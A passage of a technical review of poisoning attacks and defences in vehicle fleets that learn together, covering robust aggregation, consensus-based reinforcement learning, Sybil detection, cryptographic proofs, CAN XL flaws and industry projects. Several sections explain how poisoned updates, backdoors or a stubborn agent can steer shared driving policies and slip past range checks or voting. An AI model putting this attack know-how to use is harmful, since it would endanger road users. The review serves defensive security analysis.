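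The results still depend heavily on the two constants, λ and ψ. Of the five values of λ the researchers tried, only λ = 10 stopped all eight attacks. Four attacks succeeded with λ = 1 and two with λ = 100. Setting ψ to 0.1 instead of 1 caused crashes in 18% of scenarios with no attacker, because the server discarded too many honest gradients. A real operator would have to choose both constants before knowing the attack. The researchers also tried a version that adjusts λ during training, and it withstood the two attacks they tested. But with the constants they used, λ can't fall below 8, so this version started close to a value they already knew to work.

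The study's other strengths are that it includes an attacker who knows the defence and reports how often SecApp wrongly excluded honest participants, which was 2.5% of the time without an attack and less than 4% under every main attack. SecApp also kept its perfect score with 40% of participants malicious, but failed once malicious participants were the majority.

Zhang and colleagues report a no-collision rate of 100.0% for SecApp, but with rounding this could include up to 25 crashes in 50,000 scenarios. That is the most allowed by the 99.95% minimum that they say a learned driving system needs to meet in validation. SecApp's mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out collisions, because it shows only that training approaches a point where the policy can't easily be improved.

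The experiments also included three backdoor attacks, which succeeded 82% to 90% of the time with plain averaging and about 3% of the time under SecApp. But the no-collision rate with plain averaging was only 14% to 27%. A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary driving unaffected, so either the scenarios contained the trigger or the attacks would have been easy to notice.

In one test, five cars drove in a line, and a policy controlled the middle three. With a clean policy, the gaps stayed between 4.8 and 20 metres. With a poisoned one, the leading car braked abruptly and the car behind it kept accelerating until they collided. In another test, cars that had trained in too narrow a range of scenarios made the same mistake without any attacker. Investigators therefore couldn't tell from such a crash alone whether someone had poisoned the policy.

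### How one bad estimate passes down a platoon

A small error in a shared model can add up from car to car. Zhang and colleagues judge whether cars will collide using the stopping distance v²/(2a), where v is a car's speed and a is its constant braking rate.

Suppose a line of cars travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Each car reacts only to the one directly ahead, and it covers 15 metres before its own brakes act. The first car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 62.5 metres. Each car behind can use the stopping distance of the car ahead plus the gap, minus the 15 metres it covers before braking:

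$$s_{n+1} = s_n + g - 15$$

Here s_n is the distance car n takes to stop once it brakes, and g is the gap. With a correct model, the cars leave gaps of 16 metres. A poisoned model estimates that a car covers only 11 metres before its brakes act, so the cars leave gaps of 12 metres.

| Car | Stopping distance available, 16 m gaps | Braking needed | Stopping distance available, 12 m gaps | Braking needed |
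|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 m | 5.0 m/s² | 62.5 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 63.5 m | 4.9 m/s² | 59.5 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 4 | 65.5 m | 4.8 m/s² | 53.5 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 6 | 67.5 m | 4.6 m/s² | 47.5 m | 6.6 m/s² |
| 8 | 69.5 m | 4.5 m/s² | 41.5 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 9 | 70.5 m | 4.4 m/s² | 38.5 m | 8.1 m/s² |

With the poisoned model, each car must brake harder than the one ahead, whereas correct gaps would let it brake slightly more gently. If the cars can brake at up to 8 m/s², the ninth car hits the eighth. If a wet road lowers that limit to 6 m/s², the fifth car hits the fourth. A test with only two or three cars would not have revealed the problem.

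The crash depends on all the cars making the same error. If only the fifth car left a 12-metre gap, it would still have 62.5 metres to stop in, because the cars ahead had built up a margin. Cars with independent errors would also tend to leave some gaps too long and others too short, whereas cars sharing one poisoned model all err in the same direction.

A radio warning from the first car would prevent most of the build-up, because all the cars behind would start braking together. The third car would then have 71.5 metres to stop instead of 56.5. But the platoon would depend on those warnings, and Demir and colleagues showed that an attacker can also poison the models that screen such messages.

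### Turning a team towards one agent's goal

Vehicles that coordinate have to balance their own interests against the group's. At a junction, for example, each car gets through soonest by going first, but the group does best if some wait. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies a peer-to-peer method for learning this kind of compromise. Each agent sees only its own reward, but the agents try to maximise the team's average reward.

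Each agent estimates the team's average reward for an action and the total future reward to expect from a given situation. The second estimate is called the critic. In each round, an agent adjusts both estimates using its own latest reward, sends them to its neighbours, and averages them with the ones it receives. It then uses the estimates to improve its policy, which it never shares.

The attacker follows the procedure except that it doesn't average the other agents' estimates into its own. It learns from its own rewards and keeps sending its estimates to the others. Figura and colleagues prove that all the other agents' estimates eventually match the attacker's. Those agents' policies then serve the attacker's objective instead of the team's.

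In ordinary peer-to-peer training, each vehicle's own data pulls its model back, so a single stubborn neighbour doesn't win completely. That protection disappears here because the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. Suppose an honest agent's own rewards support an estimate of 1, the attacker always sends 10, and the honest agent gives equal weight to the attacker's estimate and its own. If the learning rate is α, the honest agent's estimate settles at

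$$\frac{10 + \alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

This is 5.5 when α is 1, about 9.2 when α is 0.1, and about 9.9 when α is 0.01. As α falls, the agent's own experience counts for less, while the averaging continues at full strength.

The attack doesn't require false messages. A car whose radio could send but not receive would have the same effect, even if nobody had tampered with it.

The demonstration of the attack used five agents on a grid of 36 squares, each trying to reach its own target without bumping into the others. All five reached their targets when there was no attacker, but only the attacker did when there was one. The simulation supports the proof, but it is weak evidence about real driving because the agents moved one square at a time and could see each other's positions.

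### Trimming what a model predicts

Dropping extreme values of each parameter before averaging, as in the rules for agreeing on one number, is a natural defence, but it can still let through a model whose predictions are extreme. Suppose a model predicts the reward in some situation by adding its two parameters. One honest neighbour holds 0 and 2, and another holds 2 and 0, so both predict a reward of 2. An attacker sends 2 and 2, which predicts a reward of 4. The trimming may keep both values because each is within the honest range.

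*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) closes this gap with a method that is also peer-to-peer. Each agent first reduces every model it receives to a single number that reflects what that model implies about the agent's current situation. It then trims these numbers to guard against H corrupted neighbours and averages the rest. In the example, the agent would compare 2, 2 and 4, and drop the 4.

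The honest agents' estimates provably stay bounded and reach agreement if no honest agent has more than H corrupted neighbours and the network is (2H + 1)-robust. The policies then end up near a good solution for the honest team, and how near depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If all honest agents receive the same reward, corrupted messages can't do any lasting harm. A fleet whose cars are all rewarded for the same thing, such as smooth traffic at a junction, would therefore be easier to protect than one whose cars are each rewarded for arriving first.

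The simulation again used five agents on a 36-square grid, with results averaged over five runs. It compared no trimming (H = 0) with H = 1 against three kinds of corrupted agent: one that ignored the others and pursued its own reward, one that always sent the same values, and one that knew the whole problem and tried to minimise the others' rewards. The honest agents did badly without trimming and learned near-optimal policies with it. When all agents were honest, trimming barely reduced performance.

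The proof covers simple linear models, but the simulation used small neural networks. More importantly, trimming protects only the exchange of estimates. A corrupted car can still park across the junction, and the others can at best learn to drive around it. The method also requires every agent to observe the positions and actions of all agents, which is unrealistic for cars spread across a city.

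*Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) proposes another defence, ComA-FedRL, which lets suspicious participants communicate less often. It greatly reduced the attacker's effect. In one experiment, it marked an honest participant as a probable adversary early in training but later corrected the mistake. FedTrident, which defends road-surface models, can't correct such a mistake once it has permanently banned a vehicle.

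### Abrupt failure of a whole team

A team can fail even when every vehicle in it works properly, and Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that military drone teams are especially exposed to this. These teams are built to cope with noise, lost messages and broken aircraft, so each drone tolerates small disagreements with the others. An adversary can exploit that tolerance with small, individually plausible distortions, timed for when the team replans, hands over a task or decides who has right of way.

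A small increase in a poisoned model's error can change the result from no effect to a possible collision. Suppose two drones are about to cross paths, and the one that will arrive second has to wait. Drone B will arrive 0.2 seconds after drone A. If a poisoned model makes B estimate its own arrival 0.1 seconds too early, B still waits. If the estimate is 0.3 seconds too early, each drone calculates that it will arrive first, and both go.

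Imani and Lan also argue that learning can make things worse, because drones that adapt to distorted feedback build the distortion into their later behaviour. Their paper gives good reasons to measure whether a team's decisions are compatible, in addition to testing each vehicle. However, it contains no experiment and doesn't show how often such failures would happen or how much access an attacker would need.

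### Finding a position without satellites

Drones usually get their position from satellites, but an attacker can broadcast false satellite signals. This could be catastrophic during tasks such as landing, according to Lancaster University's *AI-aided Safety in Urban Airspace*. A drone can instead use visual odometry, which estimates movement from changes between successive camera images.

Yuksek and colleagues applied federated learning to this task, combining models from drones that operate in different environments so that each can adapt quickly to a new one. Yuksek and Yu planned the work around a simulator with photorealistic city images, realistic sensors and aircraft dynamics. The later study reports better estimates of position and orientation. It also claims to reduce security risks, but the accuracy results can't establish that.

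A poisoned model would be a serious problem here because visual odometry adds up many small movements. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and the model misjudges its rotation by 0.1 degrees per second, always in the same direction. The drone is about 31 metres to the side of its estimated path after one minute and about 125 metres after two, because the heading error keeps growing. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel. Recognising a known landmark would let the drone correct its position, unless the poisoned model also handled landmark recognition.

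Visual navigation therefore prevents one attack but allows another, which isn't limited to the range of a transmitter. Checking the two systems against each other would be safer than relying on either alone.

### Poisoned road speeds

Ground navigation also depends on predictions of traffic speed. *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024) trained a model to predict speeds on 223 stretches of road in downtown Toronto from measurements taken every five minutes. Five simulated roadside units trained models and a central node combined them, so this was federated learning with a server.

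Their defence, Vehicular AttestedFL, checks whether each participant behaves as though it is really learning. The first check is whether the participant's model moves closer to the shared model over time. The second is whether its successive updates resemble each other. The third is whether its predictions improve on a small set of data held by the central node. The researchers rated each check against three attacks:

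| Attack | Distance to shared model | Similarity of successive updates | Accuracy on the central node's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends random values | Good | Strong | Weak |
| Trains normally, then sends random values | Strong | Weak | Good |
| As above, with attackers chosen at random | Strong | Weak | Good |

The first check did best overall. The ratings come from comparing curves of the model's error during training, and the study gives no rates of detection or wrongful exclusion. The best threshold for the first check is still unknown.

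The attacks were easy to recognise because they all involved sending random values at some point. An attacker that trained properly on false speeds would probably pass the first two checks, since its model would be learning. Only the central node's own data might reveal the problem. The checks also need a history of each participant's behaviour, which fixed roadside units can provide but passing cars often can't.

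Badu-Marfo and colleagues measured prediction error but didn't study how drivers would respond to the predictions. Suppose one route is 10 km long with traffic moving at 50 km/h, and another is 12 km long with traffic moving at 80 km/h. The trips take 12 and 9 minutes, so cars choose the second route. If a poisoned model predicted 65 km/h for the second route, cars would still choose it, but if it predicted less than 60 km/h, every car would switch to the first.

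The switch would also slow traffic on the first route. Honest cars would record the lower speeds and the model would train on them, so some of the damage would come from accurate data. If the second route emptied, few cars would be there to correct the false prediction. A test on recorded speeds can't include this feedback.

### Faults instead of attackers

Hardware faults can corrupt a shared policy even without an attacker. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) injected random bit flips into stored or transmitted data to see which faults did the most harm. Their system used a server.

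In the simpler of two tasks, 12 agents learned to cross mazes of 100 squares without hitting obstacles. Faults in the server, or in what it sent, did more harm than faults in a single agent, because the server averaged an agent's error with the other agents' values but sent its own errors to every agent. Even so, agents that learned together under server faults succeeded more often than a faulty agent that learned alone.

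Bit flips from 0 to 1 did more damage than flips from 1 to 0. The policy's values were mostly small, so their stored form contained many zeros. Flipping one of these zeros could make a value much larger, and a single extreme value can ruin a neural network's output. For example, the number 5 is 00000101 in binary. Changing its second digit to 1 makes it 69, while changing its last digit to 0 only makes it 4.

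The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred and how long it lasted. Agents recovered from small faults early in training. Larger faults near the end could destroy what they had learned, although they recovered from those too with enough further training. A fault in a single action did almost no harm because the agent could correct itself at the next step, but a fault that stayed in memory affected every later action.

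In the second task, which was closer to real flight, a simulated drone received images from a forward camera and chose among 25 actions to avoid obstacles for as long as possible. Wan and colleagues proposed two protections for such systems. During training, the server saves copies of the model so that it can restore an earlier one. When using the model, each agent checks for values outside the normal range. Across their experiments, these protections improved resilience by up to 3.3 times and added less than 2.7% in computing overhead.

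These results don't apply to deliberate attacks. Further training can repair the damage from a random fault because the fault is temporary, but an attacker can send another bad update in every round. A range check catches a value of 69 among small numbers, but an attacker would choose values within the range. For accidental faults, the experiments suggest that peer-to-peer learning has one advantage, which is that no central server can spread its errors to every vehicle at once. Without a server, each vehicle would have to save its own earlier copies of the model.

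### Filters that override the learned controller

If a fleet's learned policy may have been compromised, a safety filter can limit what it does. The filter is separate software that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any that would be dangerous. Automatic emergency braking works on this principle. The policy in the study by Zhang and colleagues set the car's acceleration directly, so its crash rates are best read as the risk without such a filter.

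For a car following another, the filter could require a gap of at least

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

where v is the car's own speed, τ is the delay before its brakes act, b is the braking it can rely on, u is the speed of the car ahead, and B is the hardest that car could brake. In the platoon example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, the delay is 0.6 seconds and they can brake equally hard, so the required gap is 15 metres. The filter would reject the poisoned policy's 12-metre gap without knowing anything about the attack.

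That works only if the filter's numbers don't come from the poisoned model. If the filter used the model's estimate that the car covers 11 metres before braking, it would accept 12 metres as safe. A poisoned road-surface model could cause a worse error. Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle on a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 77.5 metres to stop. If the model classifies the road as dry and the filter assumes braking at 8 m/s², the filter intervenes at 54 metres and the car hits the vehicle at about 15 m/s (55 km/h).

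A filter can also endanger the car behind. If one car's filter brakes at 8 m/s², that car stops in 39 metres. A car 12 metres behind it would have only 36 metres to stop and would hit it, even if it braked equally hard. Every car in a platoon therefore needs a filter that maintains a safe gap before anyone brakes, not just one that reacts in an emergency.

Filters do little against decisions that are harmful but not immediately dangerous. A filter that enforces stopping distances won't stop a system from sending every car down the same congested road, or from leaving four agents short of their targets while a fifth reaches its own. A filter that keeps a drone away from obstacles won't detect that the drone is following the wrong street.

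They could still help to detect poisoning. If a policy that rarely needed correction suddenly triggers the filter many times a day, it may have been poisoned. This evidence comes from the vehicle's own sensors rather than its neighbours' updates, so a coalition of corrupted neighbours can't hide it by agreeing with each other. A change in driving conditions, such as the arrival of winter, could also cause the increase, but in either case the vehicle would have a reason to go back to an earlier model or drive more cautiously.

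### Missing closed-loop tests between peers

None of these experiments combines peer-to-peer learning, an attacker and realistic vehicle movement in one closed loop. Zhang and colleagues simulated vehicles under attack, but with a server, and they say SecApp's robustness without one is still unknown. The two studies led by Figura tested attacks between peers, but their agents moved around a small grid with no speed, momentum or braking distance.

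Adding realistic movement to a peer-to-peer test could change the results, because how vehicles drive determines which ones exchange models. A poisoned policy that makes cars bunch together keeps them within radio range for longer, giving the model more chances to spread. A policy that makes them stop or crash may take them out of the exchange. Experiments with a server or a fixed set of links omit this effect of movement, so they could overstate or understate how far a poisoned controller would spread through a fleet.

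## Tests on real machines, and what deployed fleets do

Outside simulation, researchers have tested parts of the problem separately. They have attacked a test bench that imitates a car's internal network and lab robots that were trying to agree on a direction, but neither was learning a shared model. Swedish companies and research institutes are working out how fleets could train models together, but their project descriptions include no tests with corrupted updates. The physical evidence is therefore more about how a vehicle might recognise a false neighbour, or become one, than about how well a learning fleet would withstand an attack.

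### Robots that check where a message comes from

A machine can judge a neighbour by more than the content of its messages. In *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Stephanie Gil of Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) and her colleagues propose cy-trust, a number between 0 and 1 for how far one machine should rely on another, or on a stream of data, when making a decision. As Harvard SEAS's *Do You Trust Me?* describes it, a vehicle would calculate the number from its sensors, the context, the network's behaviour and past experience, and give less influence to data with low cy-trust.

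In Bouhaddi and Adi's proposal, reputations depend on the updates that neighbours send, so colluding neighbours can manipulate those reputations. Cy-trust can also use physical evidence. For example, if a hacked search-and-rescue robot claims to be searching an area it never visited, another robot's camera could show that the hacked robot isn't there.

In Gil's lab, a blue team of robots tries to agree on something, such as a heading, so that they can move as a platoon. A red team launches a Sybil attack, in which a few robots pretend to be many. Each blue robot analyses the radio signal carrying each message to work out whether messages from supposedly different robots come from the same physical source. It uses the result to give each claimed identity a trust score.

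This is possible because a radio signal reaches the receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls and other objects. The directions and strengths of the arriving signals form a pattern that depends on where the transmitter is, so messages that one robot sends under six names share the same pattern, unlike messages from robots in different places.

Suppose three honest vehicles hold 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, as in the earlier examples, and a single attacker sends 10 under six names. The mean of the nine values is 7.0, and the median is 10 because the false names are a majority. If the honest vehicles recognise that all six names belong to one transmitter and count it once, the median falls to 1.05. The radio check restores the honest majority that the median depends on, though it doesn't show that the attacker is lying.

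A vehicle could instead use the trust scores as weights. If each false name had a score of 0.05 and each honest vehicle a score of 1, the weighted average would be about 1.8. A low score still leaves each false name some influence, so an attacker could compensate by sending a more extreme value. The blue robots avoid this by eventually ignoring the identities they distrust.

They need some time to do so, because a single radio reading can be wrong. Suppose each reading is right 70% of the time and a robot goes by the majority of its readings. It would be wrong about 8% of the time after 11 messages and less than 3% after 21. Cars that broadcast ten safety messages per second would need about two seconds to send 21. However, this assumes the errors are independent. A lorry that blocks the direct signal could distort every reading while it is in the way.

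Harvard SEAS reports that the blue robots learned to ignore the likely attackers and carried on with their task. It doesn't say how many attackers the robots identified, how long this took, or how often they ignored an honest robot by mistake. The experiments show that the method can work on physical machines, but they don't show how reliable it would be in traffic.

If the scores are reliable, a network could tolerate more corrupted vehicles than the one-third limit allows, since that limit applies to vehicles that can rely only on each other's messages. But an attacker with several transmitters in different places would look like several vehicles. And a hacked car using its own name and radio would pass the identity check, no matter what it sent.

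A vehicle can check a warning against its own sensors more easily than it can check a model update. If it receives a warning that a lorry is braking ahead, it can use its radar to verify this within moments. A model update is a list of numbers that may affect how the car recognises ice next winter, and the car cannot check that effect using today's sensor readings.

### What a signature or a proof establishes

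Connected vehicles have a more conventional way to identify each other. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) describes the North American system, which gives each enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates. The vehicle signs every safety message with one of them, and receivers verify the signature before acting on the message. An outsider can't produce a valid signature, and timestamps help receivers catch messages that someone has recorded and sent again.

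The system can't verify whether a message is true, so a hacked car with valid certificates can send correctly signed reports of a false position or a nonexistent hazard. It may also be able to pose as several cars, known as a Sybil attack, by cloning certificates or using withdrawn ones before news of the withdrawal has spread. Medam cites experiments in which Sybil attacks worked over real vehicle radio channels.

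Vehicles can report misbehaviour to the certificate authority so that it can revoke the offender's certificates. This works best when a lie soon becomes obvious. If a car falsely reports that it is standing in the middle of a junction, every car that drives through the junction has evidence against it. A corrupted update may do no visible harm for months, and by then the sender has used many certificates. A coalition could also falsely accuse an honest car that has driven in snow, and the car's unusual update would seem to support the accusation.

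Safety messages leave little time for any of these checks. Cars send them every 100 milliseconds, and a false emergency-braking warning that reaches the planning software can make a car brake. Medam proposes that the car decide within 10 milliseconds whether to accept, drop, quarantine or pass on each message. A roadside computer would have up to 50 milliseconds to assess uncertain messages using observations from several vehicles. When in doubt, the car would pass the message on, because dropping a real emergency warning could cause a crash. No experiments have tested this design.

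Learning can happen much more slowly. In the same design, updates to the detection models spread through a cloud server over minutes or hours. A car could hold a neighbour's update overnight and test it before using it, but it has no time to do that with a warning about the car in front.

Cryptography can also check how a vehicle produced an update. *Post-Quantum ZKP for Privacy-Preserving Authentication and Model Verification in Decentralized CAV*, by Andriambelo, Moradpoor and Maglaras, proposes a peer-to-peer scheme for connected vehicles. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. With such a proof, a car tries to show that it computed its update correctly while keeping its training data private.

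The car trains on its own data. It then creates a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the update so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and a proof that the update is valid. Its peers check both. They also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the update, and compare it with the hashes of earlier updates to detect copies. This catches only exact copies, because changing even one parameter slightly produces a completely different hash. Finally, the peers use a robust rule, such as a trimmed mean, to combine the updates that passed.

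The scheme still needs that last step, because a car can compute an update correctly from false data. Suppose a car photographs a wet road and someone changes the label to "dry". If the car trains on the picture exactly as the procedure requires, its proof is valid, but the update still teaches other cars' models to classify wet roads as dry.

Signing each picture inside the camera would make pictures harder to swap, but it wouldn't protect the labels. The camera would also sign a picture of a stop sign that someone had covered with stickers. At each stage, cryptography can show that nobody altered the data after a certain point, but not that the data were right at that point.

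Proofs are more useful against model poisoning. If the proof covers the whole agreed training procedure, an attacker who multiplies an update by ten can't prove that the update came from that procedure. The attacker has to poison the training data instead, which usually gives less control.

Andriambelo and Moradpoor (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graph Sharing in Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested a related scheme that combines proofs, reputations and a blockchain. Their experiments had 100 participants, 20% of them malicious. The success rate of poisoning attacks was 65.15%, compared with 69.94% under standard federated learning, so the scheme stopped about one in 15 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It protected privacy much better. Attackers trying to learn whether a vehicle's data contained a particular fact succeeded less than 0.5% of the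 time.

The proofs added little overhead. Creating and checking one took 0.123 seconds per update, the data sent per round grew from 35 to 45 KB, and accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. But 35 KB holds only about 9,000 parameters at the usual four bytes each, while a model with a million parameters takes up 4 MB. The time also depends on the computer. If a car needed the full 0.123 seconds for each of ten neighbours, it would spend 1.2 seconds per round on proofs. That delay is negligible when training runs overnight, but it matters when another car is about to drive out of range.

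### What two cars can exchange before they part

Peers have to send each other whole models, or large parts of them, and cars may be in range for only a few seconds. Suppose two cars have a radio range of 100 metres and drive towards each other at 25 m/s (90 km/h) each. They are in range from 100 metres before they meet to 100 metres after. At a relative speed of 50 m/s, they cover those 200 metres in 4 seconds. If they drive in the same direction and one is 2 m/s faster, they stay in range for 100 seconds.

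If the link carries 6 megabits per second, this is what one car can send to the other:

| Size of update | Time to send | Oncoming car (4 s) | Overtaking car (100 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 KB | 0.06 s | Fits | Fits |
| 4 MB (a million parameters) | 5.3 s | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| 400 MB (100 million parameters) | 8.9 minutes | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Real exchanges would take longer because nearby cars share the radio channel and the second car has to send its model too. Compressing the model or sending only part of it would shorten the exchange, although sharing models in pieces weakened the defences tested in the Delft thesis.

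A short contact also gives a car little evidence about its neighbour. The radio check might need only seconds, but a reputation takes many rounds to build or lose. Under Bouhaddi and Adi's rule, newcomers start with full trust, so a corrupted car that met every other car only once would never have a reputation below 0.7. Starting newcomers at zero would prevent this, but then no car could learn from cars it meets only once.

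Vehicles that travel together for a while could form a temporary group. Xia, Zhao and Vinel observe in *Dynamic-PBFT* that most work on decentralised federated learning assumes a stable group, but nobody controls which vehicles stay together on the road. They adapt Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a voting procedure that lets a group agree on one result as long as fewer than a third of its members are corrupted.

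In this version, a vehicle can join between rounds if the group's links are reliable enough. If a vehicle loses contact during training, it saves its progress and resumes when it reconnects. The group waits only as long as the vehicle still needed to finish. A vehicle that is 70% of the way through a ten-second task has three seconds to return before the group discards its work, presumably because it has driven off in another direction.

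The method reached agreement with a median of about 180 messages, compared with 300 for ordinary PBFT. But each agreement took 0.9 time units instead of 0.6, and managing arrivals and departures cut throughput from 6.6 updates per time unit to 2.7. In a group of 15 vehicles, raising the share of corrupted members to 30% also reduced throughput, from 3.8 updates per time unit to 2.1.

These results come from a simulation of at most 15 vehicles, which didn't train any models. Each vehicle contributed 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 instead. The vehicles moved at most a metre per step in each direction, inside a square 100 metres across, and had a communication range of 100 metres, so most of them were in range of each other nearly all the time. Contacts ended mainly because the simulation disconnected vehicles at random, not because they drove apart.

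The defence was also easy to get past, because it rejected only numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, and all the honest numbers were within that range. If 3 of the 15 vehicles sent 0.99 for every number, they would pass, and the average would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6. The vote would then make every vehicle adopt the same wrong value. PBFT prevents disagreement about the result, but it does not limit how wrong the result can be the way a robust aggregation rule does.

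On-board computers also limit which defences a car can use. Clipping a neighbour's model takes little more computation than averaging it, but defences that test models on local data require the car to run every model it receives. Testing ten models on 200 pictures each, at 20 milliseconds per picture, would take 40 seconds per round. The car could do this while parked if it had enough memory to store the models, which would be 4 GB for ten models of 400 MB each.

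The FREEPORT project at RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, could provide measurements from working vehicles. RISE expected to demonstrate on-board data processing on at least 20 vehicles and aimed to connect 50 heavy electric trucks. It also planned to compare federated learning methods.

### How Volvo and Zenseact train their models

Cars on sale already warn each other of hazards, but the warnings pass through a company's computers. The Greek article *Η Volvo θέλει έναν «φύλακα άγγελο» μέσα σε κάθε αυτοκίνητο*, from 4troxoi.gr, describes a software update for Volvo's EX60, EX90 and ES90. When a car's cameras and sensors detect a large animal such as a deer, the car sends the location to the cloud, which warns other compatible Volvos approaching the area. Cars from other makers can receive the warnings if they take part in a European data-sharing programme.

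These cars exchange locations, not models, and the learning happens separately. Åsa Haglund, Volvo's head of safety, says the new cars can collect large amounts of information, which the company can analyse and use to train its software. A false report could therefore trigger a needless warning and, if nobody screened it out, later become a misleading training example.

Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software, has looked for alternatives to collecting all its data in one place. AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, calls customers' cars an untapped source of data for Zenseact. Sending all their recordings to a server would take too much bandwidth and raise privacy problems for drivers who visit sensitive places and for pedestrians who appear in the pictures.

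Zenseact led a project on federated learning in vehicle fleets from January 2023 to June 2026. *Federated Fleet Learning*, the project description published by Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, outlines a plan for vehicles to train models on board and either send their improvements to a central system or exchange them directly with other vehicles. This is one of the few cases in which a company that makes driving software has named peer-to-peer learning as an option, but the description does not report that any fleet has done it. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes vehicles sending their local improvements to be merged into a global model, and says the project could use the development fleet of Zenseact and Volvo Cars.

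The projects that followed also concentrate on federated learning. Vinnova's *DREAM* (2025) describes work by RISE, Zenseact and others that runs until August 2027 and includes a testbed and real-world validation. According to RISE's *DREAM*, the partners will collect data with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles and study how to compress and combine updates. RISE has also advertised a thesis within the project that would use data on a central server alongside training in the vehicles.

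Vinnova's *DART2* (2026) describes a smaller project in which RISE and Zenseact will evaluate NVIDIA FLARE, a software platform for federated learning, until June 2027. They will test methods in "cross-silo" settings, which usually involve a few large participants, such as companies or data centres, rather than thousands of individual cars. The project description refers to industrial use as still to come.

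RISE and Zenseact have also published a study of how cars can train models together to detect obstacles and other road users without sending pictures to a data centre. RISE's summary, *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, doesn't say whether a server combined the updates or whether the researchers tested any attacks.

The study also covers how knowledge can pass from one generation of cars to the next, which matters for security too. According to RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, another thesis proposal in DREAM, new vehicles often have different sensors and hardware, so their models have different structures. One approach, knowledge distillation, trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs.

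Clipping, trimming and distance checks all compare the same parameter in different models, so they can't be used between a model with ten million parameters and one with fifty million. Cars of different generations with models of different sizes would have to compare their models' predictions for the same pictures instead. A defence proven for parameters doesn't automatically work for predictions. Distillation, which trains one model on another's predictions, could also pass on an old model's mistakes, including those caused by poisoning.

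All this evidence comes from one manufacturer and its Swedish partners, so it doesn't rule out that another company's fleet learns peer-to-peer. It suggests that Volvo and Zenseact train models for current cars centrally, are developing federated learning, and may later use direct exchange between vehicles. Central training also lets a manufacturer test one finished model before any customer's car uses it, which peers can't do.

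### From one hacked computer to a corrupted vehicle

Most studies of corrupted updates begin with a corrupted vehicle and leave out how it was corrupted. A modern car can have dozens of computers, which control parts such as the brakes, steering, sensors and entertainment. They exchange messages over an internal network, usually using the controller area network (CAN) standard. A new version, CAN XL, is faster and carries larger messages, and driver-assistance systems in future cars will probably depend on it.

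Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL. The researchers confirmed them in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a physical mock-up of a vehicle's network. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, disconnect another computer, or send different information to different systems. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN. CAN XL also has every known weakness of the older versions in its core rules for sending messages and handling errors.

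To exploit the flaws, an attacker must already control one of the car's computers. If that computer is the entertainment system, and it shares a network with the computer that trains the car's model, the attacker might be able to change the sensor readings the model learns from without altering the training software. This is data poisoning, and the car would sign the resulting update with its own valid certificate.

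Sending different information to different systems could make the attack harder to notice. If the brakes received the correct speed and the training computer received a false one, the car would drive normally while its model learned from the false speed. The demonstrated attacks targeted a network, not a learning system, so this remains only a possibility.

A flaw in a standard could also affect many cars at once. Saman Zonouz, one of the researchers, points out that every device that follows the standard inherits its flaws. The proofs discussed earlier hold only if corrupted vehicles remain a minority. If one break-in method worked on every car of a certain model, and most cars in a fleet were that model, an attacker could exceed that limit without buying or faking any extra vehicles. A fleet with a mix of car models would be safer in this respect, but its cars would find it harder to combine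 their machine learning models.

Manufacturers still have time to act, because few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. Georgia Tech says the researchers proposed changes to the rules that would prevent several of the attacks, and recommended that the computers authenticate their messages and watch for unusual activity. They reported the flaws to the makers of the devices they tested, and one maker has released a fix. Any remaining flaw could last a long time, since cars stay on the road for a decade or more.

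### What the rules ask of manufacturers

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life before a new type of vehicle can be approved. Its list of threats includes Sybil attacks and false messages from impersonators, and it calls for vehicles to verify that the messages they receive are authentic and intact. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard, sets out a process for finding and treating such risks without prescribing particular technologies.

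A manufacturer whose cars learned from each other would have to treat corrupted updates as one of these risks. But neither document specifies what share of corrupted neighbours a fleet must withstand or which aggregation rule it must use. Verifying that a message is authentic and intact also doesn't catch the properly signed updates based on false data described above.

According to AI Sweden, EU data-protection law is one of the obstacles to collecting recordings from customers' cars. This gives manufacturers a reason to train models on board. The law doesn't favour peer-to-peer training over training coordinated by a server, since both leave the recordings in the car. The EU's AI Act leaves most of its requirements for AI in cars to vehicle-approval law.

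In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published recommendations for the car industry. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues point out that a model can change its behaviour as it learns from new data. They recommend testing models and data throughout their life instead of once during development, and continuously checking the training data for tampering.

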